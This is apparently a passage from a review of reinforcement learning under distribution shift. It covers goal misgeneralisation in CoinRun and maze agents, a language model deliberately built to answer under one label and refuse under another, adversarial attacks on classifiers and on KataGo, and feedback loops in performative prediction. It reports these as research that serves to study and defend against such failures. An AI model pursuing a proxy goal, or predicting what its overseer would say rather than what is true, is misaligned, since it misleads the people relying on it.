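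| Game | In training | In testing | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in any reachable place | Generally ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with coloured shapes | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem |
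| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

Generating more levels does not help here because every level still has the coin at the end, although it did close the generalisation gap in the earlier CoinRun experiments. The agent missed the coin far less often when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and larger shares helped more.

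An agent that cannot see the coin will still sometimes bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Agents that had trained only with the coin at the end collected it more often than this baseline, so the coin still had some influence on them.

The agent needed more varied training in the cheese maze than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance improved on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This may be because heading for the corner still brings the agent close to the cheese, whereas running to the end of a CoinRun level can leave the coin far behind.

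In the maze with coloured shapes, the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Calling this a failure assumes that the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, but the training reward is consistent with either goal.

Keys and chests differs from the other games because collecting keys was an imperfect substitute for the real goal even in training. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, but keys were scarce in training, so an agent that concentrated on finding them did well. In testing, the agent made detours to collect keys it had no use for. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display.

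### Which wrong goal did the agent learn?

An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level may be trying to move right or to reach the wall there. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. The agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached this wall.

PPO trains a policy (the *actor*) alongside a value function (the *critic*), and the two learned different things from the same episodes. The actor's behaviour fitted "move right", while the critic's estimates fitted "reach the wall". Those estimates peaked just before the wall and fell once the agent was through. Across 950 images, they were much higher near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So even if the critic learned the correct values, the actor might not learn the correct goal.

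Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following fixed reactions to what is in front of it. On artificial paths in a small grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to paths that always led to the goal's old position, and 7% to paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for games like CoinRun the evidence comes from interventions such as the permeable wall.

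### Why training does not settle the question

Reward can only distinguish between goals that call for different behaviour somewhere in training. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make this precise. Let U be the intended utility function, Ũ another one, and S the set of conditions available in training. Training is *ambiguous* between the two if

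$$\arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[U] = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[\tilde U] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in S,$$

which means that the same policies are optimal for both. Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if, under some other conditions, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U. In CoinRun, U rewards touching the coin and Ũ might reward reaching the right-hand end.

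Their lemma covers training methods that may produce any agent that is optimal in training. If training is ambiguous between the intended goal U and a substantially diverging goal Ũ, such a method may produce an agent that maximises Ũ in new conditions. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an agent that maximises Ũ elsewhere can do just as well in training as the intended agent.

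The lemma shows that this failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training methods favour some optimal agents over others, and these biases determine which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal when it depends on simpler features than the real one or offers more frequent rewards, as keys did. They add that training must also be varied enough to produce robust skills. Otherwise the agent memorises sequences of actions and stops acting competently when conditions change.

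### Is this just shortcut learning?

Classifiers have a closely related problem. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a classifier can score well by detecting grass, and it may then miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) called this *shortcut learning*. As with the moved coin, two rules fit the training data equally well, and the network learns the one that fails later.

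Researchers disagree about whether agents add anything new to out-of-distribution failure. Langosco and colleagues argue that they do, because RL separates capabilities from goals, which are hard to tell apart in a classifier. An agent's capabilities correspond roughly to its grasp of how the environment works, and its goal to the reward it seems to maximise. A classifier that labels a cow on a beach "camel" gives one wrong answer, and it is hard to tell from that answer whether it lacked a skill or applied a skill to the wrong question. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference by what the shortcut replaces. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent has a shortcut *reward function*, which can guide many actions in many places.

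Shah, Varma and colleagues, who introduced the term, took the broader view in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals* (2022). One of their examples is Gopher, a language model trained to predict text rather than by RL. They prompted it with example dialogues in which the model asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a needless question before answering. It could do the arithmetic, but its behaviour fitted the goal "ask questions, then answer" better than the goal "answer".

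Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether pieces of code are correct. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. These predictions differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, so more labels of the same kind cannot show which one the model has learned to make.

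A model trained on labels can also learn an unintended goal, so the type of training signal does not determine whether this failure can occur. It matters more whether the model acts repeatedly and responds to the results, because a single answer seldom reveals a goal. The goal becomes apparent when an agent adapts to obstacles and still ends up in the same wrong place. Acting repeatedly also gives the agent more opportunities to pursue that goal.

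### Drifting towards a constant

Networks can also fail in a simpler way, with outputs that drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* that this often happens, and that the constant is close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with log loss, that prediction is the frequency of each class in training. If half of the training photographs show straight road and a quarter show each of two kinds of bend, a badly corrupted photograph will tend to get probabilities near 50%, 25% and 25%. They attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals inside the network, so that the output depends mostly on learned constants.

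This is consistent with the coin experiment, where moving the coin changes only the arrangement of the level. The platforms, enemies and coin still look as they did in training, so the parts of the network that produce skilled movement receive familiar input. A cracked lens or heavy noise may make that input unfamiliar, and drift then becomes more likely. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it remains a hypothesis until someone varies both the distance from the training data and the ambiguity of the goal in one experiment.

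A policy that always gives the same output can also appear to pursue a goal. If most training actions in CoinRun are moves to the right, a policy that had stopped responding to the screen would also run right. The agents that ignored the coin were still responding to the screen, since they got past obstacles. Kang and colleagues suggest using the drift towards a constant output by designing the task so that the best constant output is a cautious one, such as asking for help. This offers little protection against goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's behaviour stays responsive and confident.

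### Searching for the levels that matter

If a few randomly placed coins can correct an agent's goal, one remedy is to find such levels and practise on them more often. Engineers seldom know in advance which wrong goal to look for, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues use *regret* to find them. For a policy π in a level θ, regret here is the gap between the best possible expected return and the policy's own:

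$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Standard RL maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels, whereas *minimax regret* training aims to minimise the policy's worst-case regret. In practice, an adversary keeps choosing levels where the current policy has high regret, and the policy trains on those.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about each objective. Suppose that a mouse searches mazes for cheese, with returns between 0 and 1. The cheese is in the corner in all but a fraction α = 0.1% of training mazes, and training stops at any policy within ε = 1% of the optimum. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training can stop at this policy. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, and ignoring it lowers the return by more than 0.9 each time, the mouse's average loss is more than 0.9. In general,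 whenever α ≤ ε, training can stop at some policy that pursues the wrong goal and loses more than βC on average after deployment. Here β is the share of deployment levels that separate the two goals, and C is a lower limit on the loss in each of those levels.

Such a mouse is unacceptable under minimax regret, however rare those mazes are. The theorem assumes the policy observes the whole level, so some policy has zero regret in every level. Any policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has at most ε regret in every level, and so in any mixture of levels. If the agent sees only part of each level, the bound must also include the regret that no single policy can avoid.

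Choosing levels by low return instead would not work as well. In a maze where walls cut off the cheese, every policy earns nothing, so the regret is zero. An adversary looking for low returns could still choose that maze repeatedly without teaching the mouse anything.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid-worlds: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish (where the mouse may learn to seek the dish), and keys and chests. They varied the share of levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried none. Ordinary training on a fixed mix produced agents with the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, so the share needed varies by task.

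They compared two adversaries. One stored and replayed high-regret levels, while the other also made small edits to them. In the corner task, every regret-based method they tried learned the right goal when 1% of the levels were separating levels. The editing adversary did best when it received the exact maximum return for each level. It then prevented the failure in all three tasks at every share of separating levels above zero, even one in 100,000. It could also succeed with no separating levels in the original mix if its edits could create them.

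That exact maximum came from an algorithm that solves each maze, and nobody has an equivalent for driving. The practical alternative is to use the best return any attempt at the level has achieved so far. In keys and chests, this estimate was so inaccurate that training with the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training. Chests are rare in the separating levels there, so the agent seldom opens many by luck, and the adversary underestimates how much return the agent is missing. The approach also requires a correct reward in the unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

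### Predicting the goal from the training history

Knowing which wrong goal an agent is likely to pursue is more useful than knowing only that it could pursue one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained some agents further with a different object. They tested each of the resulting 108 agents in 276 new environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 episodes.

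Training had never required the agents to choose between two such objects, but their choices were consistent enough for a single score per object to summarise each agent's choices well. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the object chosen more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Most objects scored below the option of reaching nothing before time ran out, so the agents did not pursue objects indiscriminately.

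Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour, which seems to conflict with the finding that an agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But the pattern depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross mostly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly sought red things. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature.

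Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model that they call *latent policy gradients*. A simplified version shows the idea. Give each feature a weight, let an object's value be the sum of its two weights, and let training raise both weights of the goal equally until its value reaches 1:

1. Training on a red diamond sets red to 0.5 and diamond to 0.5.
2. A red cross is now worth 0.5 already, because it is red.
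3. Training on the red cross has to add only another 0.5, so red rises to 0.75 and cross to 0.25.

An agent trained only on the red cross would have a weight of 0.5 for crosses. The agent trained in both stages values a blue diamond at 0.5 and a blue cross at 0.25, although its latest training rewarded crosses. Reversing the order of the stages reverses this preference. In the full model, some features can also gain weight faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another.

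The full model had 57 fitted parameters and covered 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting second object in the maze. It predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear-cut cases, or 79% when Brown and Young left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage was right in 77% and 72% of cases, respectively. Ignoring only the order of the stages reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point on either measure, so order matters in particular cases but explains little of the overall variation.

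Brown and Young calculated these accuracy figures on agents they had also used to fit the model, but its average error was almost the same on held-out agents. A model fitted only to one-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents much better than chance. These results come from one type of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each training history. They are good evidence that wrong goals can follow a regular pattern, but the particular weights probably do not apply to other systems.

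### A failure built on purpose

In the experiments above, researchers arranged the environment, and ordinary training then produced the wrong goal. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) went further in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, building the failure into a language model before RL began. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, and multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared in two versions, identical except for a label at the top, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B".

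Barzdukas and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on written answers from two invented characters. Alice answers A-labelled questions correctly and refuses B-labelled ones, while Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name. After this stage, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. The researchers then applied RL to A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name.

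Accuracy on A-labelled questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. On B-labelled questions it fell from 40% to 0%. Training on B-labelled questions instead had the opposite effect.

The explanation is that RL changed how often each character appeared and left the characters themselves much as they were. Let w_i be the probability of character i, r_i its average reward in training, and R̄ the average reward of the whole mixture. If RL adjusts only the scores η_i that determine these probabilities, then

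$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R).$$

Suppose Alice gets 60% of A-labelled questions right and Bob, who refuses them all, gets none. If the two are equally probable, the average reward R̄ is 0.3, so Alice's score rises and Bob's falls. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every character with less than the highest reward eventually disappears from such a mixture. When Bob disappears, the mixture also loses his correct answers to B-labelled questions, even though nobody penalised those answers.

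This result clearly separates skill from behaviour, although the model only refuses, which is not quite the same as competently pursuing another goal. The questions are the same under both labels, so harder material cannot explain the 0%. The model also answers 63% of them under one label, so it has not lost the scientific knowledge.

This constructed demonstration shows that RL can improve performance on one set of prompts while harming it on another set that needs the same knowledge. It also gives researchers a model with a known fault for testing detection methods. It cannot show how often the fault arises naturally, because Barzdukas and colleagues wrote the refusals into the fine-tuning data themselves. The CoinRun experiment with the moved coin is better evidence on that point, since nobody taught the agent to ignore coins.

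The same drop to zero occurred with three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when two question sets replaced the labels. The separation was slightly less complete when the characters were distinguished by reasoning in English or Chinese instead of by giving a name. Barzdukas and colleagues changed these features one at a time and had difficulty changing them all together, so a more natural version of the failure may be harder to produce.

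Another experiment tested whether regular retraining would help. It used three characters, which answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. The model initially behaved mostly like the first character. RL on questions labelled 2025 made the second character dominant, and further RL on questions labelled 2026 made the third dominant. Each round fixed the failure on questions labelled with the year it covered, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at 0% throughout.

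## Are policies easier to defeat deliberately than classifiers?

In the tests described so far, nobody searched for the conditions in which a finished model does worst. A deliberate opponent does, which makes an attack the worst case of distribution shift. Under ordinary shift, a model's score is an average over the new conditions, but an opponent can find one bad condition and repeat it. If a road-image classifier fails on one photograph in 10,000, it is 99.99% accurate on average, but an opponent who finds that photograph can make it fail every time.

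The damage depends on what the opponent is allowed to know and change, which researchers call the *threat model*.

### Small changes to an image

An *adversarial example* is an input that has been altered deliberately, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A toy classifier that multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds the results shows how tiny changes can matter. A small colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and each number, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by at most 8/255 (about 0.03). If the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.02. If every change pushes the total the same way, it moves by 0.96, which is 55 times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but they also combine thousands of inputs.

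*Robust accuracy* is the share of images that a classifier f gets right whatever the permitted change δ:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\left[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\right].$$

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the image. Nobody can try every δ, so researchers run a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly.

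RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinary classifier with 94.78% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. The main defence is *adversarial training*, which includes altered images in the training data. The top-ranked model in April 2026 had 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, while a well-known defence from 2018 had 44.04% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the top-ranked model on RobustBench has 42.66% robust accuracy.

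For ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best robust accuracy of 62.12%, with 78.80% on unaltered images. The permitted change is only half as large, at 4/255. On unaltered ImageNet images, robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than standard models with the same architecture. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024, so these figures may lag behind the best current results.

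A stronger attack can lower any of these scores. The ImageNet leader uses MeanSparse, and the score of a CIFAR-10 model with the same technique fell from 75.28% to 73.10% under a test designed for it. The score of one older defence fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

### What a sequence adds

Policies are vulnerable to the same kind of change. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested RL agents using existing methods for making adversarial examples. Changes too small to interfere with human perception sharply reduced the agents' performance, whatever the task or training algorithm.

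An attacker can also choose when to attack a policy. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) describes earlier work on attacks timed for particular steps, then studies attackers who alter only part of the input at chosen moments and cannot see inside the network. If an attacker can alter one image in 100, a classifier makes at most one extra mistake per 100 images. When a policy is driving a car, one altered image can do much more damage, but only where a mistake is hard to undo, as with the policy's own errors.

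An opponent who shares the policy's environment doesn't need to alter any input. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated robots that play two-player games, including a penalty shootout and a contest between two humanoids in a round arena. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps against older versions of their opponents. The attackers were new opponents trained to beat them, and everything the victims observed was a true view of the game. (In the relay test, agents also failed in states that other agents had reached, but nobody had chosen those states to cause failure.)

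These victims played worse than humans would, so they might have been vulnerable simply because they weren't very good.

### Weak players that beat a superhuman program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learns by playing against itself, which is called *self-play*. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then looks ahead. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

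The adversaries could only make ordinary moves. They trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network on any position, but they had no access to its weights.

One adversary, trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early at the end of the game and lose under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched with a simple rule about when it may pass.

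Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It wins by capturing a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, so researchers call its strategy the *cyclic* attack. It won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search. Against the unpatched version, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

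Yet this adversary loses to human amateurs, whom a stronger player than KataGo should beat easily. It beat KataGo by finding a situation that KataGo evaluates very inaccurately. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99%, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture.

Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a player of amateur strength should never win such games. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. He could win even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate project by Timbers and colleagues.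 Its adversary beat a replica of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo follows, in 65% of games at 800 visits.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. After more training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

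Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence and two others. They expected Go to favour the defender, because the programs are far stronger than humans, the attacker can only make legal moves, and resisting attacks is part of playing well. The table shows how often new adversaries won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the work.

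| Defended program | New adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more attack positions | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
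| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| New program with a transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Training on attack positions protected KataGo against the original adversary but not against new ones. The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position.

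**Repeated rounds** of training against adversaries were meant to cover more attacks. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained partly against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against in over 95% of games at 256 visits. But the last adversary, trained with 26% as much computation as the defended KataGo, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defended KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, which suggests that the defence did make attacks harder.

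Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo's architecture explained its vulnerability to the cyclic attack. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that it learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe. The researchers trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, but the cyclic attack still worked.

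The cyclic attacks differ in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences, and a novice can learn to defend against all the attacks. The networks apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning to handle rings in general.

Training against far more attacks might fix this, but finding attacks takes a lot of computation. In the nine rounds, it took 18 times as much as defending. The 2025 thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* presents MADRID, a method that might reduce that computation. It searches for situations in which a policy does badly, and it doesn't need to train an adversary to find them.

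### Why strength in self-play is no guarantee

Game theorists measure worst-case weakness by *exploitability*. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the average amount that a player could gain by switching to the best reply while the others keep their strategies:

$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal N|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal N}\left[\max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\right],$$

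where 𝒩 is the set of players, u_i is player i's expected payoff, and π_{−i} stands for the other players' strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, two players who always choose rock both score 0. Either could score 1 by switching to paper, so the exploitability is 1. If both choose at random with equal probabilities, neither can gain by switching, and it is 0.

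Simple self-play may not find the random strategy in rock-paper-scissors. A learner that always plays the best reply to its current self moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. It beats its previous version every time but never becomes harder to exploit. *Fictitious play* instead trains each new policy against the average of the earlier ones. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that the exploitability of that average falls towards zero, a guarantee that simple self-play lacks.

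A strong Go program can lose to a weaker player, even though stronger players usually win, because the positions it encounters depend on its opponent as well as on its own policy. Suppose a program loses whenever a certain kind of position arises, and this happens in one self-play game in 10,000. Fixing the fault would change its average results in self-play by at most 0.01 percentage points, so training provides little signal to correct it. But an opponent who can bring about such a position in 97% of games will win at least 97% of games.

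KataGo's developer similarly argued in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn them well, and that what it learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, though they can't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning.

More recent results in other games are mixed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents to exploit an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. These opponents earned about 1 point per round against an early version of the agent, and less and less as its self-play continued. This is evidence that self-play can reduce exploitability, at least in a small game. However, the opponents' earnings are only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because a better opponent might have earned more.

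*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a two-player environment, policies trained against a varied population of opponents were harder to exploit than a policy trained alone. Still, a newly trained opponent eventually beat every policy more than half the time.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies a different attack, in which the attacker removes some of the victim's available actions. Self-play agents were vulnerable to it across seven environments and five algorithms. In one family of poker games, the advantage of targeted removal over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. These results don't show what an ordinary opponent could do, since one can't change the rules.

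### Can the success rates be compared?

Without a defence, attackers succeed almost every time in both settings. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets no attacked image right, and KataGo at 4,096 visits loses 97% of its games against the adversary. With defences, the classifier looks better, since it keeps 74% robust accuracy while the defended Go programs still lose many games to new adversaries. But image accuracy and game win rates measure different things, and both depend on limits the researchers choose. Allowing larger changes to the images would lower the classifier's accuracy, and giving the Go program more search lowers the adversary's win rate.

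The attackers also have different powers. Most attacks in AutoAttack use the classifier's internal gradients, but they can make only tiny changes to a given photograph. The Go adversaries can steer a whole game towards any legally reachable position, although they have no access to gradients. Adversarial training of a classifier therefore has to cover only a small neighbourhood around each image, while a Go program has to handle a vast range of positions. A classifier would also be harder to defend if the attacker could submit any photograph of a left bend, from any angle and in any light.

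A fairer comparison would test one steering network with one permitted change to its camera images, measuring both its errors on recorded frames and the outcomes of complete drives. Huang and colleagues come closest, using the same kind of small change that fools classifiers, but a drop in game score can't be compared directly with a drop in accuracy.

The Go results are also weak evidence about reward as a training signal. KataGo's network is trained by supervised learning on the program's own self-play games, to predict the moves that its search prefers and the winner of each game. A network trained on human games would also face positions that its opponent helped to create. Whether it misjudged ring-shaped groups would probably depend on how often they appeared in the human games.

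## When do classifiers suffer from feedback loops too?

When people act on a model's predictions, they can change the data the model receives later. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers to other roads. Both models learn from labelled examples, but they influence their future inputs, as a reinforcement learning policy does.

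Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. They write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. The loss to expect from that model is its *performative risk*:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Here θ determines both the predictions and the data used to score them. Perdomo and colleagues point out that RL fits the same formula.

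### When does retraining settle down?

Engineers usually respond to changing data by retraining on the latest examples:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

When a classifier changes the data it is later retrained on, the retrained model may change the data again. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

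For example, suppose a shop forecasts weekly sales of a game and gives it more shelf space when the forecast θ is higher, so that average sales are 10 + kθ. Under squared error, the best new forecast is the average of the latest sales. Starting from a forecast of 0, retraining gives:

| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
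| 10 | 19.98 | 259.6 |

With k = 0.5, the forecast approaches 20, and its distance from 20 halves in each round. A forecast of 20 produces average sales of 20, so it is stable. With k = 1.2, every increase in the forecast produces a larger increase in sales, and the forecast grows without limit. (In a real shop, k would fall once the shelves were full.)

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. They call D(·) *ε-sensitive* if

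$$W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2,$$

where W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the shop, raising the forecast by 1 moves every outcome by k, so ε = k. The loss must also curve upwards at a rate of at least γ (*strong convexity*), and its gradient must change no faster than β times the change in the parameters or the data. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model. For squared error in the shop example, β = γ, so the condition is k < 1.

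If any one of these assumptions fails, retraining can fail to converge. Suppose a road jams whenever it is forecast to be clear, and stays clear whenever it is forecast to jam. Retraining then alternates between the two forecasts forever. The outcome's sensitivity to the forecast is unbounded, because a tiny change in the forecast near the point where drivers change their minds reverses the outcome.

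A stable model does not always have the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to a bank. Suppose the bank forecasts that customers will repay with probability 50% + θ, while the true probability is 70% + 0.2θ, because a higher forecast brings a lower interest rate. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which is exactly right, and the average squared error is 0.1875. If the bank forecast 83% instead, only 77% of customers would repay, but the average squared error would be slightly lower, at 0.1833, because outcomes are more predictable at a 77% repayment rate than at 75%.

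Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation used the records of 18,357 real people but simulated their reactions. Applicants altered three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look like safer borrowers. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants changed these features a little, and diverged when they changed them a lot. Retraining with one gradient step per round also converged when the changes were small, even though none of its settings met the theorem's condition, so failing to meet the condition does not guarantee divergence.

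The theory of performative prediction assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data twice. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) drops this assumption and lets seasons, policy and markets change the data too. The best model then changes over time, so the goal can no longer be convergence to a fixed model.

### Patrols and recommendations

The bank's forecast changes what its customers do. A model can also enter a feedback loop by changing only what people record. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. In their simplest version, one officer patrols two districts, and an urn contains balls of two colours, one for each district:

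1. Draw a ball at random, put it back and send the officer to that district.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
3. If so, add another ball of the same colour.

If both districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in either district is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Early luck determines the share, and later data does not correct it. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the second district. At first, that district adds 11 balls for every 10 from the other, which raises its share of patrols and therefore its share of discovered crimes.

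Ensign and colleagues then simulated patrols using figures from Oakland. Based on estimated drug crime rates, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the first of two districts, but the simulated system eventually sent all of them there. Including crimes reported by residents reduces the error, since residents can report a crime regardless of where the police are. Under the formula Ensign and colleagues derive, giving equal weight to crimes reported by residents and crimes discovered by police would send about 60% of patrols to the first district.

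The correction discards some of the crimes that police discover. If police spend 90% of their time in district A and 10% in district B, the system ignores 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. A then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 times its crime rate to the data and B contributes 0.1 × 0.9 times its own, so the difference in patrol time cancels out. In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial system, the correction moved the predictions close to the right ratio, although they remained noisy.

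These loops are all simulated. The Oakland figures combine real police records with estimates of drug use, but no officers were actually deployed. The correction also relies on police and residents recording crimes in proportion to the true rates, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

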